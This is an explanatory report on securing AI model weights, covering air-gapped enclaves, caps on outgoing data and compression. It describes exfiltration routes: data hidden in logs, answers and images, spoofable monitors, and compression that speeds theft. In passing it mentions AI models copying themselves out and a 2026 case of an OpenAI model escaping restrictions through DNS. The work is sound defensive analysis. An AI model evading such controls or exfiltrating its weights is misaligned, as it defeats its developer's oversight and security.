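A coin theft also shows up in public. Outside observers reported that something was wrong at Binance for several hours before the exchange confirmed it, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). Copying model weights, however, leaves the original files intact and creates no public record. To detect it, the developer has to rely on its own access logs and network monitoring, which a capable intruder may be able to alter.

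Owners sometimes get stolen coins back. Tether and Circle issue digital currencies tied to the dollar and can block individual addresses. After the Binance theft, Tether froze about $1.6 billion and Circle froze more than $800 million. The first freezes came about an hour after the theft began. By then the thieves had exchanged about $786 million for currencies that no company can freeze. The thieves who took $610 million from the Poly Network in 2021 returned nearly all of it.

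Nobody can freeze a copied model, and a thief who returned one could keep another copy. Binance could also replace the missing coins with its own money, since bitcoins are interchangeable. After a theft, a developer still has its model but has lost exclusive control of it and can't buy that control back.

### What a developer can adopt

Exchanges create important keys in a key ceremony, or signing ceremony, in which staff follow a written procedure in front of witnesses. Hong Kong's financial regulator told exchanges in August 2025 to generate and guard their keys on air-gapped devices, according to a summary by the law firm Mallesons. The offline staging machine in the vault procedure serves the same purpose as these devices.

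The Coldcard thefts show why the ceremony should also protect against a faulty device. Staff can generate one random number on each of two devices from different manufacturers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ:

1011 combined with 0110 gives 1101.

If the two numbers are independent, the result is at least as hard to guess as the stronger of the two. A weak key is somewhat less dangerous for a vault than for a Bitcoin wallet, because a thief can test guesses for a wallet key against the public ledger but would need the encrypted weights to test guesses for a vault key. But if someone copied the encrypted file before the developer discovered the fault, encrypting the weights again would not protect that copy.

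Developers most need to copy the independent checks on withdrawals. Suppose a request on the screen reads "copy the retired model to the test cluster", but the actual command sends a newer model to an attacker-controlled machine. Three executives could approve it in good faith, as Bybit's signers did. Hong Kong's regulator wants exchanges to approve transactions on dedicated devices with few functions and limited connections. For weights, each approver could use a device that reads the actual command and displays the file's hash and destination, which the approver would compare with a printed record. The devices shouldn't all run software from the same supplier, because one compromised update could then make them all display false information.

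An approval should also be narrow. The authorization at Binance specified no amount or recipient and did not expire, so one signature was enough for repeated thefts. An approval to release weights should specify one file, one destination and one time window, and work only once. According to the news site CoinGeek, the Hong Kong rules also require whitelists (lists of permitted destinations) and strict control over additions to them. Whitelisting is easier for a developer than for an exchange, because an exchange has to pay thousands of customers at addresses they choose, while a vault may have only two or three legitimate destinations.

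Binance lost most of the money in 20 minutes and needed almost four hours to revoke the authorization on Ethereum. A one-day wait between approval and release would give a vault's staff time to notice a false request and cancel it, and would cause little inconvenience for a retired model. Hot wallets can't have such a delay, because customers expect their money quickly. TRM Labs recommends that exchanges prepare and test a procedure for revoking authorizations in advance. The same advice applies to a vault, but revoking an approval only helps if it happens before the copy leaves.

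Limits on the size of a transfer need more adaptation. Coinbase sets withdrawal limits, and when it moved about $5 billion to a new cold storage system, it emptied one old address at a time, waiting for each transfer to arrive before starting the next. The move took four working days, according to Cryptonewz's *This is How Coinbase Just Moved USD 5 billion in Crypto*. If a mistake or theft had occurred, Coinbase would have lost only the coins then in transit. A developer can release its archived models one at a time for the same reason, but it has to release the whole file for any single model. Splitting that file into parts can still help if staff check the destination before sending each part, because a thief can't run half of a model's weights the way they could spend half of an exchange's coins.

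## How does an isolated enclave work inside a connected network?

A weight enclave protects models while they are in use, which an offline vault can't do. Researchers send work into the enclave from outside and get results back. In the strictest published design, the network around the enclave has no internet connection either. A cheaper version keeps the research network connected to the internet, and its weak points are the services and administrators with access to both sides of the boundary.

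### The SL5 Task Force's design

The strict design comes from version 0.1 of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* shows that a June update left the network design unchanged. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It thanks security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic and the former security chief of Google DeepMind for their input, although this doesn't mean they endorse the draft.

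The design puts an air gap around the whole "SL5 Network", where the developer does its research. Inside that network, a second boundary separates the weight enclaves from everything else. The enclaves protect the models that the developer has decided need SL5.

| Zone | What runs there | Code | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on protected models | Tested and signed programs only | A guarded link to the SL5 Network with a hardware cap on outgoing data |
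| Rest of the SL5 Network | Experiments, lower-risk models, researchers' terminals | Unreviewed code allowed in confined machines | Encrypted links between the developer's own sites |
| Outside world | Customers, suppliers, the internet | Any | None; outside data enters only after screening |

The Task Force includes the outer air gap to protect assets other than weights, including research code, training data that an attacker could poison, and model outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. Research secrets can be only a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out in 2025, so an enclave without the outer air gap can protect the weights while leaving the research about as exposed as before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set separate security levels for research ideas. They start dividing the network at the third of five levels and consider isolated facilities at the top two.

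Machines that work directly on the weights belong inside the enclave. This work includes training, inference (as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* confirms) and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's outputs.

Only approved programs run inside an enclave. The developer tests each one and signs it cryptographically, and the accelerators check the signature themselves. An intruder who controls the host, the ordinary computer an accelerator is attached to, still could not start their own program. Current chips fall short of this design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the check on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor.

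Signing programs one by one also leaves a gap, because an intruder could run approved operations in an order that nobody intended. For example, one program might copy a block of memory into a buffer and another might write the buffer to a log. Each is harmless in its usual place, but together they can send out weights. The draft suggests that the chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or that the developer could merge operations into larger programs and check each as a whole.

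Reviewing every experiment this way would be far too slow, so the rest of the SL5 Network allows unreviewed code. The Task Force mainly has in mind a model that does AI research. The model runs in the enclave, writes an experiment and sends the code out as text, and a confined machine outside runs it. This also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out, because these experiments never run on a machine that holds its weights. The model would first have to exploit a flaw in the software that serves it, or get a malicious program through review.

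Each enclave has to fit within a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves, but no network link may connect them directly, and anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centers, because chips normally exchange gradients over the network throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead run RL separately and exchange gradients on drives once a day. A set of 16-bit gradients for the reference model takes up 2 TB, which would fit on one drive, so the limitation is the delay rather than drive capacity.

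Offices in other cities, such as San Francisco, can join the SL5 Network over long-distance links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Connecting offices this way partly answers Steven Adler's objection that disconnecting the data centers would mean moving research teams into them. However, each office has to meet the same building rules as the data center. These ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, normally ban windows, and require interlocking double doors at every entrance.

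The staffing rules may be a bigger obstacle. The Task Force defines five clearance levels, and only people with the highest, designed for custodians of weights, may enter these rooms without an escort. Two authorized people must also be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules mean that a researcher at a terminal in San Francisco needs either a custodian's clearance or a constant escort.

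### Keeping the research network online

A developer can also restrict access to its weights without disconnecting its researchers. OpenAI described such a network in June 2024. The company applied tighter controls to its whole research environment rather than to a separate enclave, but an enclave inside a connected network would use much the same tools.

OpenAI ran research jobs on Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines. Before a job started, the system checked the privileges and network connections requested for it. The system blocked all outgoing traffic except to addresses on an approved list. Some riskier jobs ran inside gVisor, an extra layer of software between a program and the operating system. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give an employee the access they needed, and people checked the suggestion.

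A list of permitted addresses is weaker than an air gap, because some permitted sites may accept uploads from anyone. If researchers need a public code-hosting site, for example, an attacker can open an account there and upload the weights. OpenAI tried to keep its list short by using private connections to outside services wherever it could.

The connected version is much quicker to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to stop organized criminals and insiders, covering 31 methods of attack. A developer should be able to introduce these controls in stages within 6 to 12 months. The SL5 draft concentrates on measures that need years of planning, such as new buildings and changes to chip designs.

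OpenAI's account predates its 2026 changes, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable ones.

### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher is working on the reference model, which her employer keeps in an enclave under the Task Force's rules. Her desk is outside the enclave. The times in this example are illustrative.

In the morning she changes a few lines of the training program. On a connected cluster she would start the job at once and have the first results within minutes. Here she can try the change immediately on a small model outside the enclave, but it must be tested and signed before it runs on the reference model. If the change needs a software package from the internet, the package first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal network, where software screens it and a person examines anything flagged.

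While she waits, she looks at another run's loss curve, a graph of the model's prediction error at each training step. At 8 bytes per step, a run of 100,000 steps produces 800 KB of data, which is easily small enough to send out of the enclave. The enclave makes little difference to this part of her work, except that she can see only the measurements that the signed program records. To add one, she has to submit a new version of the program.

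Next she wants to find out how the model represents dates. She needs its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. If the model has 100 layers with 16,000 activations each, at 2 bytes per number, that comes to

100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 MB per token.

A million tokens would produce 3.2 TB, more than the weights themselves. On a connected cluster she could save all of it and explore it for weeks. Here the analysis has to run inside the enclave and only a summary can leave, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend for large outputs. The summary might be a 32 KB pattern of 16,000 numbers that tracks dates in one layer. She gets her answer, but she has to decide in advance what to look for, and she has to submit another job to investigate a surprising result.

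In the afternoon a training run fails. Normally she would log in to the faulty machine, inspect the values in its memory, change a line and try again. The draft forbids interactive coding in an enclave, and a copy of the machine's memory can't leave because it would contain weights. Every guess about the cause therefore has to become a program that someone reviews. If she needs six guesses and each takes 10 minutes to test, the work takes an hour on a connected cluster. With a four-hour review before each test, it takes

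6 × (4 hours + 10 minutes) = 25 hours.

Cutting the reviews to 15 minutes would reduce this to two and a half hours, which means much of the delay from an enclave depends on how fast its reviewers work.

The developer can sign common diagnostic tools in advance. A tool that scans the weights for extreme values and reports their positions could have found the 32 corrupted parameters in the Meta case without a new review. But the tools have to be narrow, because approving one that runs any command the researcher types amounts to allowing interactive coding. The researcher can also reproduce some faults on a smaller model outside the enclave, though not those that appear only at full scale.

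A connected enclave could follow looser rules. RAND's SL3 benchmark lets staff work with weights through software that makes copying hard, so the researcher could keep an interactive session and lose much less time. But an attacker who takes over her computer gets the same session.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that strictly dividing information, as American government programs usually do, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. To avoid this, the later draft proposes moving as much work as possible out of the enclaves. It doesn't estimate how much this approach would still slow research.

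### How enclaves fail

Computers rely on servers to supply software, store logs and check who is logging in, and companies often run one set of these servers for the whole network. If an enclave shares those servers, an attacker can get in through them without breaking through the firewall at the boundary.

Software packages are the most direct route into the enclave. An attacker who controls the shared package server can alter a program that the enclave later installs, and the altered program runs next to the weights. Signatures prevent this only if the signing system is secure. In many companies an automated pipeline builds and tests each program, so anyone who controls the pipeline can have malicious code approved. OpenAI restricted who could create or start the pipelines for its infrastructure and required several people to approve changes to the code those pipelines deployed.

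The enclave sends its logs out to a log server. An intruder in the enclave can hide pieces of the weights in log entries and collect them from the log server if it is less protected. A one-way link, which RAND includes in its design for secure inference centers, stops the log server from sending commands into the enclave, but the outgoing path still needs a limit on volume.

A shared identity service may be the most dangerous of these, because it determines which users are authorized. An attacker who controls it can create an account with access to the weights, and every other system will treat that account as legitimate. OpenAI's 2024 network used Microsoft's Entra ID, which checks for suspicious logins. Those checks help against stolen passwords but are much less effective against an attacker who controls the service itself.

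Even DNS can defeat a separation, as happened when the OpenAI model got around its restrictions in September 2026. The SL5 draft builds on a catalog of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and the catalog's guidance on information flow explicitly covers routing and DNS traffic.

The remedy is to give the enclave its own package, log, identity and name servers. This adds work for the operations team. It can also leave the enclave's machines, which need security fixes most, running outdated software, because each fix must pass review first.

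Administrators can also connect the two sides. If someone reads email and manages the enclave from the same laptop, malware in an attachment can reach the enclave through that person's session. The Binance attackers similarly used an engineer's legitimate permission to launch programs. Separate accounts and devices reduce the risk, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive commands reduces it further.

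Some of the administrators may work for another company. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls for technical barriers that keep a cloud provider's engineers and data center technicians from accessing the weights without authorization. A NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), begins to address this division of labor. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by data center operators, their tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators' duties.

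Exceptions weaken an enclave more gradually. A team needs one extra connection to meet a deadline, the security staff allow it, and nobody removes it afterwards. OpenAI called it "vital to allow exceptions" in some cases, provided that other safeguards make up for them. A developer that grants two exceptions a week and never withdraws them has 104 after a year. If each one gives an attacker an independent 1% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one works is

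1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴ ≈ 65%.

If every exception expires after 30 days, only about nine are open at any time, and the chance falls to about 9%. OpenAI has put time limits on employees' access to sensitive storage, and a developer could do the same for network connections.

### Does an enclave need an air gap?

In 2024, OpenAI doubted that "air gap" was a useful goal, calling it "an underspecified term" that understates the compromises of isolating inherently connected services. It contrasted weights with cryptocurrency cold wallets and the master keys behind website certificates, which can stay offline. Weights are useful only if customers can send requests to the model and researchers can train it.

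OpenAI preferred what it called flexible network isolation. The most sensitive systems would be able to work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. Administrators would still manage these systems, but through management networks with similar protection. OpenAI didn't think this would suit every use, and gave internet-facing tools as an exception.

The complaint about the term "air gap" is fair. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls weight enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", although a guarded connection carries code in and results out. The surrounding network has an air gap in the usual sense, but it can extend between cities and takes in screened data. Readers therefore learn more from asking which connections remain, and what an attacker would have to control to open another, than from asking whether a network is air-gapped.

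The two approaches differ more on the second question than on the first. An attacker who takes over the right administrator's account can reconnect a network from anywhere if software settings keep it offline, but if no cable leads outside, someone has to enter a guarded room and install one. Flexible isolation also requires more software at the boundary, and Thiergart argues that any added complexity gives attackers more to exploit. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports her argument, since both escapes that year got past separation that depended on software.

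The availability argument is strongest for models with paying customers. The Task Force is planning mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best models would be worth more for internal research than for sale. Such a developer would lose less by cutting those models off from the internet. Even so, Thiergart's open questions in 2025 included whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

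RAND is more optimistic about inference and says that developers could build its secure centers today with proven technology. The centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is reasonable for a finished model that answers questions, but much harder to accept in research, where people change the code every day.

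Physical separation doesn't stop a dishonest custodian or malicious code in an approved package. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with several encryption devices, and whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack. A connected enclave with its own services is probably enough against criminals and most insiders. If the attacker is one of the most capable states, the Task Force has the better case, because such a state can be expected to eventually find a mistake in a complicated set of software rules.

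A developer can start with the connected version and prepare for the stricter one. If the enclave already has its own servers, staff and facility, disconnecting the surrounding network later would mainly change where researchers work and how outside data reaches them. The developer would need to build the secure offices in advance, because construction takes longer than the six months the Task Force allows for the switch.

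## How much does a limit on outgoing data protect?

A limit on outgoing data can make stealing a large model take weeks or months instead of hours, even if the attacker controls every machine behind the limit. The protection depends on how much data legitimately has to leave. A research enclave sends out little, so its limit can be very low. A cluster that serves millions of customers may send out as much data in a day as the whole model contains, so a limit there mainly gives the developer time to notice a theft.

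### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are very large and the text a model writes is small, so a developer could cap everything its serving machines send out at a level that allows customers' answers but not a quick copy of the model. In the best case, the machines would send out less data over the model's whole period of service than the weights take up, so an attacker would have to enter the building to get a full copy.

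Greenblatt based his estimate of this lifetime output on the Chinchilla scaling rule, a recipe for getting the most capable model from a given amount of computing, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. He assumed that a top model would process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in service as in training, and possibly far fewer than in training. A developer with more demand than that would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. He concluded that a top model's output probably won't exceed the size of its weights by more than a few factors of ten.

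The reference model would train on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose that a tenth of the tokens it processes while serving users are answers and the rest are prompts, which never have to be sent out.

| Tokens processed in service | Tokens in answers | Output at 2 bytes per token | Output at 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion (as many as in training) | 2 trillion | 4 TB | 25 GB |
| 2,000 trillion (100 times as many) | 200 trillion | 400 TB | 2.5 TB |

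The last column uses Greenblatt's optimistic guess at how far a developer could compress text with the help of a weaker model. The reference model takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter, so its lifetime output could be from 1/40 to 400 times its size.

His own example was GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. He assumed that GPT-4 took up 1 TB and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, the output would be

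8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits = 8 × 10¹³ bits = 10 TB,

or a tenth of the model. At 2 bytes per token, however, the same books would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times as much as the model. The favorable result therefore depends on the compression.

Caps protect smaller models less. Developers often train their most heavily used models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which keeps them small and cheap to run. Greenblatt pointed out that such models generate many more tokens than they have parameters. He put the chance that caps could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful defense at about 60%. He warned that he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

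### How long a theft would take

A daily cap is easier to analyze than a lifetime one. The time a thief needs is

days to steal = (model size / compression factor) / (daily cap × share of the cap usable unnoticed).

The compression factor measures how much the thief can shrink the weights before sending them. The usable share is less than 100% if the thief has to leave room for normal traffic to avoid discovery. For the 1 TB reference model, the formula gives these results:

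| Daily cap | Compression factor | Usable share | Days to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 GB | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 GB | 4 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 100 GB | 4 | 10% | 25 |
| 1 GB | 4 | 100% | 250 |

In the fourth row, for example, the thief has to send 250 GB and can send 10 GB a day, so sending it all takes 25 days. The factor of 4 is only an illustration.

Those 25 days help only if somebody notices the theft before they are over. A developer can also aim for a theft so slow that the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. To make the theft last a year even if the thief uses the whole cap, with a compression factor of 4, the cap would have to be

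1,000 GB / (4 × 365) ≈ 0.68 GB a day.

A limit of 680 megabytes allows 340 million tokens of text at 2 bytes per token. A research group could work within this limit, but a popular public service could not.

To make slow copying harder still, Redwood Research suggests that the developer regularly shuffle the model's neurons, the units in each of its layers. Their order is arbitrary, so software can rearrange them along with their connections without changing the model's answers. A thief who copies a tenth of the weights each day would then end up with ten pieces that don't fit together. The thief could sort the neurons back into a fixed order before each transfer, but that takes extra work on machines the developer may be watching.

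### Where the cap goes and what enforces it

Every route out of the enclave, including log feeds and the management network that administrators use to repair machines, has to pass through one shared link where the cap applies. Limits on individual servers are not enough. If 10,000 servers may each send out 100 MB a day, an attacker who controls them all can take a different ten-thousandth of a 1 TB model from each and have the whole model within a day.

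Software on the servers can't enforce a cap against someone who controls those servers. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe a similar problem with limits on traffic between machines. They tested these limits for a different purpose, which was to let an outside inspector confirm that a cluster was serving a model and not training one. They call their software-only version "trivially spoofable" because the party under inspection runs the software that reports the figures. Their monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a sender could time bursts to fall between readings.

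The simplest hardware cap is a slow port. Equipment that supports no more than 10 megabits per second, a common speed for office networks decades ago, can carry at most

10⁷ bits per second / 8 × 86,400 seconds = 108 GB

in a day, whatever software runs on either side. To raise that limit, an attacker would have to get someone into the building to replace the equipment. A person can also check such a port far more easily than a firewall with thousands of rules.

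A slow port must still be fast enough for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at other times that a thief can use. If the busiest hour needs three times the average rate, two-thirds of the day's capacity is spare. A device that counts bytes can allow short bursts and still cut off traffic at a daily total, but it is more complicated, so it needs more careful checking.

Greenblatt would use several such counters. Splitters in the outgoing optical fiber would give each one a copy of the signal. The counters would come from different manufacturing processes, so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all. They would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. The design also has to deal with side channels. For instance, an intruder can encode data in the exact timing of messages without sending any extra bytes.

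### Different caps for training, serving and links between sites

A training cluster has no customers, so the data it sends out is measurements, test results and logs. A cap of 1 GB a day may be plenty for these, and at that rate the uncompressed reference model would take 1,000 days to leave. But the cap has to go around the whole cluster, because the machines inside exchange far more data than that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between the two machines of a small cluster at about 1 GB per second during training, compared with about 10 KB per second while serving a model. A link that carries 1 GB per second could transfer the whole reference model in 17 minutes.

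A serving cluster needs a much higher limit on outgoing data because every answer has to leave it. Redwood Research therefore suggests training in a separate data center with a stricter limit, then physically moving the finished weights to the serving site.

Links between sites are hard to cap because they sometimes have to carry the model itself. Sending the reference model to a new serving site at 100 GB a day takes ten days. If the developer lifts the cap for each delivery, a thief gets regular opportunities to send out a copy at full speed. Moving the model on encrypted drives avoids this problem, and the SL5 draft requires such drives for any transfer that exceeds the enclave's cap. The receiving site needs no exception, because its cap applies only to outgoing data. RL spread across several sites is harder to accommodate because it repeatedly sends out new weights.

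### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 control

Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Its accompanying report lists the limits, which it describes as preliminary and experimental, among more than 100 new controls. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had compromised much of Anthropic's systems could still hardly get the weights out before being detected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low.

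To limit outgoing data, Anthropic's staff first had to find out what was leaving and why. The company says this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its network-level limits make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, which is a weaker claim than saying they make such a theft very difficult. Its ASL-3 security standard also doesn't cover state programs that target the company specifically, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how large the limits are or whether hardware enforces them, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

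From the start, Anthropic presented the caps as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case these became necessary. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company has built prototype environments to test how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and that it plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

The SL5 draft would require a hardware cap on the data leaving every weight enclave. The requirement is in SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a NIST control to which Thiergart and colleagues add their own guidance. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody detects an attempt to exfiltrate data. The draft doesn't set a figure, because each developer would derive one from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Developers would also monitor traffic for hidden data and regularly test whether they can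 smuggle data out themselves.

The guidance assumes that protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, it says "alternative controls are required" but doesn't specify which. It does suggest ways to keep the outputs small. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can remove it before sending the answer out. A protected model that does research could send out only the plan of an experiment, for a weaker model outside to carry out.

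### When a day's output is as large as the model

For a large provider, the SL5 draft's assumption may already be false. OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. At 6 bytes per word, that is 600 GB a day, more than half the size of the reference model. Volumes have grown since then, and by July 2025 Google was processing roughly 1 quadrillion tokens a month. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Google was sending out almost 7 TB a day at 2 bytes per token.

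It doesn't take a large cluster to produce this much text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current chips generate up to about 10,000 tokens per second each when running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. A server with 72 chips would then produce

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second,

or 124 GB a day. Eight such servers could write 1 TB of text in a day, and a cap that leaves room for all of it would also let a thief take the reference model in a day.

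Each data center can have a lower cap if the traffic is split among several. If Google's 7 TB a day came from ten data centers of equal size, each would need a cap of at least 700 GB a day, and an attacker in one of them would need about a day and a half to take 1 TB. With 100 sites, it would take two weeks. But every serving site holds the same model, so an attacker who gets into several can take a different part from each, and the attacker's daily limit is then the sum of those sites' caps. A single stolen administrator's password might give that access.

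A thief can't use most of the traffic without being noticed. Using all of it would mean replacing every customer's answer with pieces of the model, and customers would complain within minutes. The thief could instead generate fake traffic or hide data in real answers, but Greenblatt doubts that either method could carry much data for long.

Fake traffic is mainly a problem if the attacker has money. The attacker could open customer accounts, send requests and have the compromised servers reply with encoded weights. The 25-day theft calculated above requires 10 GB a day, or 5 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would be

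5,000 × $10 × 25 = $1.25 million,

which is well within the $10 million that RAND allows for an ordinary operation by a leading state agency. The extra traffic might stand out, however, and the replies would look like gibberish to anyone who sampled them.

Hiding data in real answers is much slower. The compromised server could choose between two equally suitable words, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Suppose it can hide one bit in every 20 tokens without customers noticing a drop in quality. A cap of 100 GB a day allows 50 billion tokens, which would carry 2.5 billion hidden bits, or about 0.3 GB. Sending 250 GB would then take 800 days.

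Developers can make it harder to hide data in a model's answers by checking those answers. In its October update, Anthropic describes a prototype that runs on its public service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the aim is to protect the integrity of its outputs. Such a check should also catch answers that an intruder has altered to carry data, if it runs on machines the intruder doesn't control.

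The total volume of text therefore makes a cap at a public serving site look weaker than it is. The share of that text a thief could use unnoticed matters more, and providers don't seem to have published any measurements of it. In these examples, a thief using 10% of the text would take less than a month to copy out the weights, while one using 0.3% would take more than two years.

A cap also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, though still serious. The intruder's access at least ends once the developer discovers it.

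### Images, audio and video

Other kinds of output take up far more space than text. The file sizes in this table are typical values chosen for illustration.

| Output | Size | Number that fit into 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of 500 words | 3 KB | 33 million |
| Image | 1 MB | 100,000 |
| Five-second video at 5 megabits per second | 3.1 MB | 32,000 |
| One hour of speech at 64 kilobits per second | 29 MB | 3,500 |

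A provider whose customers request a million images a day would need a cap of at least 1 TB for the images alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw a similar difference between images and text in the traffic between their two machines. At one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, close to their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, while text stayed far below it. Short videos caused less traffic than images because each one took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting a cluster's limits according to the kind of work it does.

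Data is also easier to hide in images and sound. A thief can alter the fine random variation in a photograph without viewers noticing. If 1% of a 1 MB image file can carry hidden data, 25 million images are enough to carry a 250 GB model. At a provider that delivers a million images a day, the theft would take 25 days, and customers might never see anything unusual.

The developer can avoid part of the problem by having the protected model send out a script or description, which a less valuable model outside the enclave turns into speech or a picture. This resembles the SL5 draft's idea of handing research plans to weaker models. If the protected model has to generate the sound or image itself, the developer must either accept a much higher cap or find the alternative controls that SC-7(10) calls for.

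## Can compression defeat or strengthen the limit?

Compression can help both a thief, who can shrink the stolen weights, and a developer, who can shrink customers' answers and then set a lower cap on outgoing data. In the tests published so far, the developer gains slightly more than the thief, as long as the answers are text. Re-running a sample of answers to look for hidden data slows a secret theft more than compression does. None of these measures stops a customer from training an imitation model on answers it has paid for.

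### Why a thief can accept more damage

Companies already compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits. They can't compress them very far, because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and any loss of quality makes their product worse. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression methods built for serving customers work well up to about fourfold compression, from 16 bits per weight to 4.

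A thief needs the file to be small only while it crosses the network. Afterwards, the thief can take weeks to unpack it and train the model to recover the performance lost in compression, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. Even if the copy remains somewhat worse than the original, it may still be better than anything the thief could have built.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters). They compressed each model, repaired it with further training and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

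| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The smaller model still performed well. (The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.) Repairing it took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

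The larger model lost much more. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, it scored about the same as with an existing method designed for fast inference.

The paper also claims that compression of 100-fold or more is possible, on much weaker evidence. At 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold, the restored weights of Llama-3-70B were still close to the originals on average. But Brown and colleagues didn't test that model, and a small average error doesn't show that it still answers correctly. Larger models were easier to compress by the same measure, which is concerning because leading models are far larger than the two with test scores.

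For the reference model, 1.15 bits per parameter would give a file of

10¹² × 1.15 / 8 = 144 GB,

about a seventh of its size at 8 bits.

### Does compression cut theft from months to days?

Brown and colleagues estimate that compression reduces the time for a theft "from months to days". Their scenario is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB at 16 bits, behind a public service. The thief controls the server and up to 200,000 customer accounts, and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their upper figures give these times:

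| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

"Months to days" therefore applies to a service that sends out images as well as text. With text alone, the theft still takes half a year. Adding one image per account each day speeds it up 51-fold, more than the compression does. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than in the test where the smaller model lost 8 points.

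A faster theft is also less likely to be caught. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability 0.999ᵀ. For the text-only service, compression raises this probability from about 0.2% to 83%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the same daily risk however active the thief is. A thief running 200,000 accounts would probably face a higher risk.

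### Defenses built into the weights

A developer could try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model for this purpose, but it became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. At best, a theft that would have taken 25 days would take 27 or 28.

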